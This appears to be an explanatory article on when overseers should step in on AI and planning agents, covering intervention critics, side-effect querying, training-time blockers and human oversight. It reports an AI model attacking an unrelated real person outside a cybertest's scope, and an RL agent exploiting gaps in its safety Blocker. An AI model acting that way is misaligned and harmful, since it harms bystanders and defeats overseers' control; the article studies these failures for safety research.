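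*Helpful Information Sharing for Partially Informed Planning Agents* (2023) studies this other case, with a cautious agent that acts only when it knows the outcome. In one example, a robot tries to cross a room with dangerous obstacles. Its sensor detects when an obstacle is next to it, but not on which side, so the robot keeps backing away until it has tried every path and gives up. The overseer looks for the fewest facts that guarantee the robot a way through, and finds that it only has to tell the robot that two particular squares are free. The person with the repaired oven needs this kind of good news as well as the bad news that the kitchen overseer has to give someone who is too confident.

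### Saying less so as to say more

In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested whether an assistant can save speaking time by leaving out what the listener can work out. Their 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers from four drones and had to click on each number that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing told them about most or only a few of the problems to come. A voice assistant helped them during the scene, but it couldn't announce everything in the roughly 17 seconds a scene lasted.

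One version of the assistant described each problem in full, in the order they arose. The other took the briefing into account. If a participant already expected trouble with drone 3's battery, this version said only "battery low" and used the time saved to announce something else.

| Share of problems caught | Full descriptions | Fitted to the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Briefed on most problems | 82.4% | 85.7% |
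| Briefed on few problems | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| All scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance. The large gain came in scenes where people knew little, and the assistant's choice of topics probably explains much of it. The assistant announced 94% of the problems that the briefing had left out, compared with 38% for the other version, which often ran out of time before the late problems came up. The shorter messages did little harm. Participants found a number that fit the message 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.9% for full descriptions, and they clicked about half a second sooner after the message began.

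Das and colleagues point out that their assistant differed in the content, timing and detail of its messages, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from brevity. They also controlled the briefings, whereas an overseer outside the laboratory has to guess what people already know. If it guesses wrong, a message like "battery low" may send them to the wrong drone.

### What the tests of the timing rule found

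Caglar and Sreedharan tested their method in four standard planning domains: running elevators, directing planetary rovers, moving balls with a gripper and flying passengers between cities. The overseer used the original model of each domain. They made the agents' models by randomly deleting five preconditions and delete effects from the original, so that some impossible plans would work in the agents' models. In each domain, they paired each of five such models with each of five problems, for a total of 25 pairs.

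These results compare two rules for when the overseer should speak up, using a planner that finds the lowest-cost plans. Under the confidence rule, the overseer speaks up when failure looks more likely. Under the pre-emptive rule, it decides using the cost estimate.

| Domain | Average step of failure | Confidence rule: average step | Confidence rule: too late | Pre-emptive rule: average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
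| Elevator | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 of 5 | 0.95 |
| Rovers | 7.0 | 6.9 | 4.8 of 5 | 2.9 |
| Gripper | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 of 5 | 1.2 |
| Zenotravel | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.2 of 5 | 0.5 |

With a faster planner that accepts longer plans, the confidence rule was too late in 2.4 to 4.4 cases out of 5. The pre-emptive rule was never too late with either planner.

The pre-emptive rule gave its warnings very early, which makes its apparent win less decisive. An average of 0.5 steps on Zenotravel means that in at least half the cases it warned before the agent had done anything. An overseer that always warns at the start would also never be late, and it would need no planner. To judge the rule, we would need to know how often it interrupts agents whose plans are fine. Caglar and Sreedharan give the step at which the observed plans would have failed, but no figures for plans that would have worked.

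The timings are also hard to reconcile with the published formula. In these tests, the cost of a failure was only twice that of a warning, so the estimated cost of waiting can't be more than 2 × P_F × c_E. It exceeds c_E only if P_F is above one half. By then, the confidence rule should have triggered a warning, if it does so whenever failure is more likely than success, as seems to be intended. The pre-emptive rule should therefore never trigger first, but it did in every domain, by two to four steps on average. Perhaps the program used next-step probabilities that add up to more than 1, or a stricter threshold for the confidence rule. Whatever the reason, the tests may not have used the rule as written.

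Speed is another problem. The pre-emptive rule took on average between 77 seconds and half an hour per problem with the optimal planner, and between one and fifteen minutes with the faster one. Working out what to tell the agent took almost five minutes more. That delay is a good reason to prepare the message in advance, which the first of the two properties above allows. The smallest message got shorter as the agent progressed on Rovers and Elevator, but stayed the same length on Gripper.

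### Blocking the way

All of this assumes the agent will listen and change its plan. An overseer that can lock the kitchen door can get the person to the left oven without explaining anything.

Research on blocking an agent's plan mostly deals with opponents. *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2018) describes how one agent can stop another whose goal it has to guess. In its example, a fugitive wants to leave a city by plane, train or bus. The police infer the likely destination from the fugitive's first moves, list the landmarks (points that every route there must pass through) and set up a checkpoint at the first one they can reach before the fugitive does.

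Like the overseer in the kitchen, the police must choose between acting early and waiting until they are more certain. On the larger of two city maps, the top guess was right in three of ten problems after a tenth of the fugitive's moves, and in six after 70% of them. But the police stopped the fugitive in five cases with the early guess and only four with the late one. They can stop the fugitive despite a wrong guess if the guessed and actual routes share a landmark. Even a correct guess comes too late once the fugitive has passed the last place for a control.

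*Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín et al., 2022) later improved on this by letting the police move before they know the destination. The patrol car heads for a centroid, a position with the lowest average distance to all the places the fugitive might be going. This stopped opponents more often than standing still did. A human helper could likewise prepare to intervene, without bothering anyone, by walking to the kitchen door while it is still unclear which oven the person wants.

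A helpful overseer has to find a landmark on the way to the undesirable state that isn't also a landmark for the goal. It can't just copy the police, who succeed when the other agent fails. The one-way door is ideal because an agent must go through it to reach the oil but doesn't need it to reach the left oven. On the grid, routes can enter Y3 from several sides, so the only such landmark is the pit itself, and the overseer would have to fence it off.

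Blocking works even on an agent that doesn't believe the overseer, or that knows about the seedlings and doesn't care. But the agent learns only that one move is impossible. Someone who finds the door locked may look for the key, because they still believe the right oven is a good choice. Weerawardhana and colleagues' walker, which never replans, would stop. If the agent can understand a message and has reason to act on it, telling it why the door is locked makes the block much more useful.

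### Acting alongside the agent

An overseer that can act physically can also mop up the oil itself, as the robot in Shvo and colleagues' example could move the medical kit. The overseer then doesn't need to know which oven the person has in mind.

Usually, though, an assistant has to know something about the agent's goal before it can act. Freedman and Zilberstein (2017) observe in *Integration of Planning with Recognition for Responsive Interaction Using Classical Planners* that by the time the assistant has recognised the goal, it may be too late to respond. They therefore combine recognition and planning, so that the assistant can start to respond while the goal is still uncertain.

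Freedman and Fukunaga (2015), in *Integration of Planning with Plan Recognition Using Classical Planners*, had already proposed a way to do this. For each fact p, the assistant adds up the probabilities of all the goals that require it:

N(p) = Σ P(G | O), summed over the goals G that include p

The necessity of a fact p is the total probability of the goals that require p. A helper works towards every fact whose necessity is above some threshold, and an opponent works to make those facts false. Suppose someone is spelling a word with blocks, and the helper gives "mother" and "father" a probability of 0.4 each. The ending "ther" then has a necessity of at least 0.8, so the helper can start to build it without knowing which word the person wants.

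*Responsive Planning and Recognition for Closed-Loop Interaction* (Freedman, Fung and colleagues, 2019) describes a demonstration of such an assistant to about fifteen people at a conference. This was not an experiment, but it showed how sensitive the method is to its settings. With a threshold of 0.9, the assistant in the example above would find nothing worth doing. With a threshold of 0.3, it would try to put both an O and an A directly on top of the T, which is impossible. The number of turns it waited before joining in mattered even more. If it joined too early, it guessed wrong and made moves that puzzled people, and if it joined too late, the people had already done most of the work.

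*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a household robot can judge when to act on a person's false belief. In one scene, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should do nothing while his mistake makes no difference to him, and fetch the apple from the refrigerator once he looks for it and can't find it. The best system scored 36.6% on precise intervention, and models that decided directly from what they saw scored below 12.1%. Waiting until the person is stuck is sensible for an apple, but it would be too late in the kitchen with the one-way door, because a person stuck behind that door can't get out again.

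*Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Freedman, Levine and colleagues, measures this kind of help by subtracting the effort of doing the task together from the effort of doing it alone. If a blueberry pie takes nine steps alone and six with a robot, the robot's helpfulness is 3. Helpfulness is negative if the robot adds work, for example by repeatedly dropping plates, and infinite if the person could never have finished without help.

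This measure works less well for warnings. When the assistant doesn't know the person's plan, Freedman and colleagues assume the best possible one, which gives a lower bound on helpfulness. In the kitchen, that plan is the six-move walk to the left oven. The warned person also takes six moves, so the warning's helpfulness is zero. But without the warning, the person would never have reached an oven, so measured against the plan they would really have followed, its helpfulness is infinite. To measure the value of a warning, an overseer has to compare what the agent does after it with what the agent would have done without it.

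An assistant that acts can also get in the way. When the assistant at the conference couldn't find a plan, it did nothing for that turn. In a few games it was holding a block the person needed, so they couldn't finish the word.

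## When does stepping in do more harm than good?

An overseer can be right that a plan is about to fail and still make things worse by stepping in. The agent may be unable to use the warning, and an overseer that steps in often will also interrupt agents that were about to succeed. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, worked out how these effects balance and tested the result on language-model agents.

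### Recoveries and disruptions

Suppose an agent does the same set of tasks twice, once alone and once with an overseer that may intervene. A task that fails alone but succeeds with the overseer is a recovery, and one that succeeds alone but fails with the overseer is a disruption. Three rates describe the outcome:

- p is the share of tasks that the agent fails alone.
- r is the share of those failures that become successes.
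- b is the share of the agent's successes that become failures.

(Vasudev and colleagues write the disruption rate as d, which has nothing to do with the desirable goal d.) The overseer changes the success rate by

p × r − (1 − p) × b

which means: add the failures it rescues and subtract the successes it spoils. This is above zero only if

p > b / (r + b)

For example, an overseer that rescues one failure in five and spoils one success in ten helps only if the agent would fail more than a third of its tasks alone (0.1/0.3). It raises the success rate by 5 percentage points if the agent would fail half its tasks, but lowers it by 4 points if the agent would fail a fifth. The same overseer may therefore become harmful as the agent improves.

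The formula is true by definition, so it holds for any pair of runs. We can use it to make predictions only if we measure the rates on some tasks and apply them to others.

### A critic that only predicts failure

The overseer in these experiments was a critic, a small language model trained on 7,636 steps from earlier runs to predict whether a run would fail. On new tasks it had an AUROC of 0.94, which means it rated a randomly chosen step from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run 94% of the time.

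Vasudev and colleagues tested two ways for the critic to intervene when it put the probability of failure above 60%. In one, the critic undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. In the other, it let the action stand and added a warning to reconsider. The critic could intervene up to three times per task. The researchers tested each method with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, which made four versions.

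Three agents were tested on HotPotQA (questions that require several facts), GAIA (research tasks that use tools and the web) and ALFWorld (household chores in a simulated home).

| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Success with the critic, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
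| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

Even with the best version for each agent, the changes range from −30 points to about +3. The only gains were on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway. MiniMax-M2.1 did so badly on HotPotQA partly because the share of questions it left blank rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

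In every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues analyzed, the agent would otherwise have answered correctly within its first two steps. One agent was asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. It had the answer, but the critic stepped in, so it started searching. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

The best time to intervene depends on the task. One recommendation is to ban interventions in the first two steps, but in the kitchen with the one-way door, only an early warning helps. On ALFWorld, a critic that could step in only after step 5 did not help Qwen-3-8B at all.

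### How much of the harm comes from bad predictions?

Ordinary false alarms explain part of the "paradox". AUROC measures how well a critic ranks runs, but not how often its score crosses the 60% threshold. In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B got 58 right alone, and the critic intervened at least three times on each of 78 questions. The critic must therefore have interrupted at least 36 questions that the agent would have got right.

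Removing the false alarms gives a better test of the main claim. Vasudev and colleagues estimated what would happen on HotPotQA if the critic stepped in only on runs that were going to fail. In that case b is zero and intervening can't hurt, but success would rise by only 4 to 8 percentage points. Dividing these gains by the agents' failure rates implies that intervening would turn only 11% to 18% of failing runs into successes. Running the agent twice and having a perfect judge pick the better run would raise success by 7 to 11 points.

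Answers also change by chance from one run to the next. Qwen-3-8B succeeds on 57% of questions in one run and on 68% in at least one of two. So about 11 questions in 100 go from wrong to right on a second try, and about 11 go from right to wrong, with no critic involved. In the run of 100 questions, the critic's interventions came with 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions. The interventions may have disrupted no more correct answers than a second try would have, while recovering fewer wrong ones.

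The paper's pooled counts of recoveries and disruptions are harder to trust because they conflict with its success rates. Across HotPotQA and GAIA, recoveries outnumbered disruptions for Qwen-3-8B (66 to 31) and GLM-4.7 (58 to 13), which would mean that the critic helped, but both agents' success rates fell or stayed level.

### Trying it on 50 tasks first

Because r and b vary so much between agents, Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot. A developer runs about 50 tasks with and without the overseer, estimates the three rates, and switches the overseer on only if p is safely above the threshold. For Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and b about 56%, so the threshold was

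0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 82%

The agent failed 89% of the time in the pilot, so the pilot results favored intervention. Intervention did raise success on the full set of 202 tasks, but by much less than the pilot results implied. The agent failed 94% of the full set, and at that failure rate the pilot's r and b predict a gain of 8 points, while the actual gain was 1.1 to 2.8 points.

This isn't surprising for such a small sample. The pilot's percentages fit 150 runs (three per task) with 16 successes, 9 of them disrupted, and 134 failures, 16 of them recovered. If those are the real counts, the estimate of b depends on only the 16 successful runs. Intervention would then have helped 16 runs and hurt 9, and a fair coin tossed 25 times gives a split at least that favorable about 11% of the time. A pilot of this size would detect a large loss like MiniMax-M2.1's on HotPotQA, which would be about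 13 tasks in 50, but it can't distinguish a small gain from none. Vasudev and colleagues say the pilot's main use is to show when not to intervene.

### What changes when the overseer knows more

The critic had no information about the task that the agent lacked. Its warning was like telling the walker at Y2 that the walk will probably go badly, without mentioning a pit. Vasudev and colleagues also tried longer messages fitted to the situation. These raised Qwen-3-8B from 49.7% to 54.0% on HotPotQA, still below the 57.0% it scored alone, and lowered MiniMax-M2.1 from 36.7% to 24.7%. The agent's own model wrote these messages, so they contained no new facts either.

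The ceiling of 4 to 8 points is therefore specific to this critic's interventions. An overseer that supplies the missing fact can have a much higher r. In the emergency-team study by Shvo and colleagues, where missing facts were the only problem, r was 100%.

Language models make less use of good information than those people did. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback on wrong answers. A helper that knew the correct answer could explain the mistake but not reveal the answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama-4-Maverick scored 73.3% with explanations, compared with about 47% when told only that its answer was wrong. Still, the best models ended 15% to 25% below what they could have scored had they used all the feedback. These are 2025 models, and the helper gave feedback only after wrong answers, so it could not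 disrupt correct ones.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, tested a case closer to the oil in the kitchen. Partway through an ALFWorld task, they showed some agents an out-of-date view of their surroundings, then continued each run twice from the same state, once with an up-to-date view added and once without. The agent always chose its most probable output, so neither continuation could do better through random sampling.

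| What the agent had seen (106 tasks) | Failures rescued by the update | Successes spoiled by the update |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date view | 17 | 10 |
| Correct view | 2 | 6 |

The update seems to help agents that need it and hurt those that don't, although neither net effect is clearly different from zero. Even among agents that lacked the information, receiving it spoiled 10 tasks, though it was true and relevant.

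The information in the update may not have been what helped. In a separate test, ten tasks that otherwise failed succeeded with the update, but eight of them also succeeded when the agent took the extra look and couldn't see the result. Asking the agent to think again without any update, much as the critic did, lowered its score by 15 points when its view was correct and raised it by 1.5 points when its view was out of date.

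Xiao and colleagues then trained a small program to estimate the agent's chances of success with and without an update, and to step in only when the update looked worthwhile. It raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, with 11 rescues and 2 harms, and never stepped in when an agent's view was correct. A program that only looked for faulty views and stepped in about as often raised success by 2 percentage points. The difference is too small to prove much, but it fits the idea that spotting an error and knowing whether a response will help are separate skills.

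An overseer also has to know the agent it is helping. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) studied which single action to replace in a failed run, and at which step. They compared each judge's choices with those made by testing repairs on the agent itself. In ALFWorld, the agent's chance of success was 53 points lower with repairs chosen by a language model that read only the record of the run than with repairs chosen by testing. The gap shrank to 19 points when the model also knew what was inside the closed containers.

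Extra knowledge removed almost two thirds of the loss. Much of the remaining loss came from timing, since the informed judge found the best step for a repair in only 47% of cases. The best step depends on what the agent will do afterwards, which a judge may not know even if it knows every cupboard in the house.

The most encouraging result comes from *AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026), in which a supervisor runs its own checks on a data science agent's work. In one task, a wrong file path made all 158,538 test recordings load as silence, but the agent's record showed no error. The supervisor detected that the predictions were identical, found the bad path and sent the agent instructions for fixing it. Across 38 easier competitions, supervision raised the agent's average leaderboard position by 8.2 percentile points. The supervisor was a different model from the agent, so some of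 this gain may have come from its suggestions as well as its checks.

### Agents that would have recovered anyway

Counting every agent that does well after a correction can overestimate r. At Meta, a system called Wink watches coding agents and sends specific corrections, such as the right command to run. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, report that 91% of agents recovered after a single correction, as judged by a language model. But in live traffic, they found misbehavior in 15.1% of checks with corrections and 18.6% without, a reduction of about a fifth. In a randomized trial, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often.

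In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents working on computers and websites. The agents fixed 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. On the same kind of computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%. This is a reason to give better agents a little more time before stepping in, provided their next few steps are reversible. Duan and colleagues didn't run any interventions, so their data can't show which of the remaining errors a correction would have fixed.

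### When a rescue is worth more than a success

The condition p > b/(r + b) treats every task as equally important, but an overseer that guards against an undesirable state usually cares more about some outcomes than others. Suppose that a rescue is worth w times as much as a spoiled success. The condition becomes

p > b / (w × r + b)

With the ALFWorld pilot's rates and w = 10, the threshold drops from 82% to 32%. An overseer that does more harm than good in a quiz could therefore be well worth having when the agent might fall into a pit.

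Savings in computing time can also justify an intervention that never rescues a failing run. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that stops a coding agent's run when it looks hopeless. A stopped run can't succeed, so r is zero and the monitor never meets the condition. But it reduced the text the agent processed by 34%, while stopping 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. The published percentages fit 120 runs, in which the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failures and 3 of 22 successes. That could be a good trade if computing time is expensive and a person can retry the lost tasks.

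### Assistants that help unasked

Personal assistants face the same choice when nobody has asked for help. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 64 tasks on a simulated phone. The assistant sees a record of the user's habits and must act, ask first or stay silent. The benchmark separates unwarranted intervention, where the assistant acts when it shouldn't, from false passivity, where it misses a chance to help.

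Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, failed about 20 of the 64 tasks. Unwarranted intervention accounted for 60% of these failures and false passivity for 20%. This split depends partly on how many tasks call for silence, which the benchmark's designers decide. Other models erred toward passivity. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, rightly stayed silent 73.7% of the time but acted in only 31.8% of the cases that called for it.

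Neither rate means much alone. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), which tests assistants that watch and listen to their surroundings, counts any speech as a false intervention when no help is needed, so an assistant that never speaks gets a perfect score on those cases.

An assistant's help can also be unwelcome even when the user needs it. *PRISM* (2026) therefore estimates both the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user will accept it. When the need is low, it must be more confident that the user will accept. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), a study of a video game assistant, four of ten players complained that the assistant interrupted them. One of them said it commented on every change before he had finished. Players rarely objected to what it said, and several liked its explanations when they had asked for them.

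## How can people oversee an AI whose stated goal is incomplete?

Machines often behave like the walker who steps on the seedlings. A self-driving car built to minimise travel time may speed through a puddle and soak someone at the roadside. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, call this a negative side effect, an undesired result that accompanies the intended one. Giving the machine more facts may not prevent it. They point out that a robot can see the scratch it has made on a wall and still not know that anybody minds. The person overseeing the robot knows, but can't list everything they care about in advance.

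### Asking before changing things

One solution is for the agent to ask. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, a 2018 paper, describe a household robot that has to reach a switch and turn it off. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes involve opening a door or moving boxes that might hold something fragile. The robot sorts everything it could change into three groups:

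- free features, which it knows it may change, such as its own position
- locked features, which it knows it must not change, such as the position of a priceless vase
- unknown features, which nobody has told it about.

It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise, and looks for the best plan that changes only free ones. On our grid, a robot unsure about the seedlings at Y3 would take one of the four shortest routes that avoid them, and wouldn't need to ask. From X3, the same caution would add two moves, so asking might be worthwhile. In the house, every route to the switch changes either the carpet or a particular door, so the robot can't act until it has asked.

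Asking about everything would be tedious for the user. A feature is worth asking about only if some set of answers would lead the robot to change it. The robot finds these features as follows:

1. Assume that all unknown features are free, find the best plan and note what it changes. Here that is the carpet.
2. Assume that the carpet is locked and find the best plan again. This one moves a box and opens the door.
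3. Keep locking different combinations of the features found so far, until no new ones turn up.

This leaves the carpet, the door and two boxes. A third box and another door are excluded because no best plan would touch them. There are 16 ways to lock some, all or none of the four remaining features, but the robot has to search for a plan in only five of them because it can infer the answers for the rest from earlier results.

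The user may not want to answer even four questions. Suppose the robot may ask about two features, once, and has these routes (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| Route | What it changes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| over the carpet, moving a box | carpet and box | 4 |
| over the carpet, around the box | carpet | 5 |
| through the door | door | 6 |
| the long way round | nothing | 12 |

Zhang and colleagues choose the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the time the robot loses compared with asking about the best two features.

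| Ask about | Worst case | Robot's time | Best possible time | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpet and box | carpet locked, door free | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| carpet and door | carpet and box free | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| box and door | carpet and box free, door locked | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door. If it instead asks about the carpet and the box, the two features on the fastest route, the answer about the box is useless if the carpet is off limits. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example in which an existing greedy method makes this mistake. In 1,500 simulated trials on a floor with ten randomly placed carpets, the greedy method often did well when it could ask about only a few features, but fell behind when it could ask about more.

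A later paper by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with a robot that has no safe plan yet. The robot aims to ask about as few features as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

The main weakness of this approach is that the robot needs a complete model of the house and of what its actions do. If opening a door lets the cat out and the model has no cat in it, the robot can't lock that feature or ask about it. The robot also asks only because its designers built it that way. (The off-switch game, a simple model of a robot and a person who can shut it down, makes deference the robot's own choice.)

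### Giving up part of the task

A robot that follows these rules stops work if every available plan has a forbidden side effect. For smaller harms, people may prefer a compromise. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot pushing a box across a room. If going around the rug takes ten times as long, the owner may put up with some dirt on the rug.

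Their agent has two objectives in strict order. It first works out the best result it can get on its task, V*. It then looks for the plan π with the lowest side-effect penalty N(π), as long as the plan's task result V(π) isn't too far below the best:

minimise N(π), subject to V* − V(π) ≤ δ

The number δ, called the slack, sets how much of the task the agent may give up. It has the same role as w in the seedling example, the number of extra moves the walker would make, except that the user chooses δ.

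One of their simulations is a car that pays 1 for each square it crosses at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. Suppose a trip covers ten squares, three of them have puddles, and there is a pedestrian beside one of the puddles. Ignoring the discount that the researchers apply to later costs, the car does this:

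| Slack | Where the car slows down | Cost of the trip | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nowhere | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | at the puddle with the pedestrian | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | there and at one other puddle | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | at all three puddles | 13 | 0 |

To find the slack needed to avoid all side effects, the agent solves the problem twice, once with every action allowed and once without the harmful ones. The slack is the difference between the two results, here 13 − 10 = 3. If the second problem has no solution, side effects are unavoidable and the user has to choose a slack. The agent will then use as much of that slack as it needs to lower the penalty, even slightly. For example, a car with a slack of 3 would slow down at the last puddle even if that lowered the penalty by only 0.1 points.

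With no slack, the car puts the trip first and soaks the pedestrian. Putting the trip first would be indefensible if the penalty represented running somebody over, and Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their method to harms that aren't safety-critical. Somebody has to decide which kind of harm is at stake before the agent starts, because treating unknown features as locked is better for the vase, while slack is better for the rug.

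The agent has to learn the penalties from feedback. In the tests, it needed the least feedback when a person watched it work and corrected each unacceptable action, but this takes the person's constant attention. Demonstrations are easier to give, but the agent learns nothing from them about situations the demonstrator never entered.

Feedback was also less effective when the researchers removed puddles and pedestrians from the car's description of the world, because the car could then connect a penalty only with its speed. For such cases, they suggest changing the surroundings instead, for example by taking the rug away. Like fencing off the pit, this doesn't require the agent to learn anything.

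### Blocking mistakes during training

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured how much work it takes to constantly watch an agent that uses reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. Such an agent normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is unacceptable if the mistake is a catastrophe.

They used three Atari games and chose an outcome in each to count as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. The experiment had three stages:

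1. For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions.
3. The Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

The agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game without oversight. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, it cut the death rate by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

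An earlier version of the Blocker had done much worse in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level, where points are easier to get, so the agent could score more by dying in ways the Blocker missed. After 16 million frames, it found one such way, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

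Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising agents for catastrophic actions without blocking those actions, and the agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause seems to have been forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action sometimes rose from about one in a billion to 0.3. So an agent that has learned about an undesirable state may still need an overseer.

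The labour needed is

C = t × ρ × N

which means: multiply the time a person needs per observation by the number of observations per catastrophe, and by the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, they came up only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from an agent that careful would take 110 days. Overseeing an agent in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, would take at least a year.

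The conditions also favoured the method, because the researchers deliberately chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. The method would be much less useful in the kitchen with the one-way door, where the mistake comes several steps before the harm.

Researchers have since tried to make each intervention more useful. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) combines blocking with demonstrations of the task. *UniIntervene++* (2026) surveys later methods for training robots. One of them, ThriftyDAgger, uses novelty and risk to decide when a person should step in. Another, RLIF, treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person's correction doesn't have to be nearly perfect. Most of these methods still need a person to watch and decide when to intervene. *UniIntervene++* instead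 uses a second learning agent to decide when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control. This agent keeps learning alongside the robot, whereas the 2017 Blocker learned from a fixed set of examples. A person can still take over as a last resort.

### What a human overseer needs

The person watching Pong saw the game slowed down, could stop any action and knew exactly what to look for. Overseers at work often have none of these advantages. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to change it. Overseers also need time, training and clearly assigned responsibilities. An overseer without control takes the blame for harm they could not prevent, and everyone else wrongly believes that a human is in charge.

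Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight of single outputs from oversight of the system as a whole. A radiologist who corrects one AI-written report is overseeing an output, while a developer who notices that the reports are getting worse and retrains the system is overseeing the whole system. Saunders and colleagues did both, blocking individual moves and later watching recordings to find out why the Blocker was failing. If they had stopped watching after 4.5 hours, they would not have learned about the corner of the screen, however carefully they had checked single frames.

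### When the agent already has the facts

A request to a language-model agent is also an incomplete objective, because it names a task and perhaps a few limits but leaves out most of what the user would object to. An overseer can compare each planned action with the request, much as the supervising model in Canale and Soulis's online shop approved or rejected refunds before they were issued. Actions that the request neither allows nor forbids are difficult to judge. By Zhang and colleagues' rule, the agent should avoid those actions or ask first.

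In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The testers had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it attacked a person unconnected with the test, although AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

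The model had described its target as simulated, so this could have been a factual mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the scenario in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the target was a real, unrelated person and that the internet connection was real.

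The additions didn't make attacks any rarer. Even with all 16, the model attacked in every run. Yet when asked directly, with about four or more additions, it usually answered correctly that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they gave that answer.

An explicit instruction not to attack had a much larger effect. When the researchers added one to the 16 facts, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. They didn't report a test of the instruction without the facts, so we can't tell whether it would have worked without them. They also put the instruction in the summary. Developers or users would usually put such limits in their own instructions, where a model might follow them more reliably.

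The model may have been like the walker who can see the seedlings and doesn't mind stepping on them. It had the fact but gave it no weight until somebody stated the goal. Järviniemi and colleagues favour a somewhat different account, which they call "motivated reasoning". The model often argued that its target was simulated, which would have allowed it to carry on with the task, and its clearly invalid arguments all supported that conclusion. On this account, the agent does have a false belief, but its commitment to the task keeps bringing the belief back after it is corrected. The researchers suspect the cause is training that favours finishing tasks, but they call their evidence indirect because they lack information about how the model was trained. They also rely heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers, which are hard to verify. In many other runs, models attacked without mentioning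 real-world harm.

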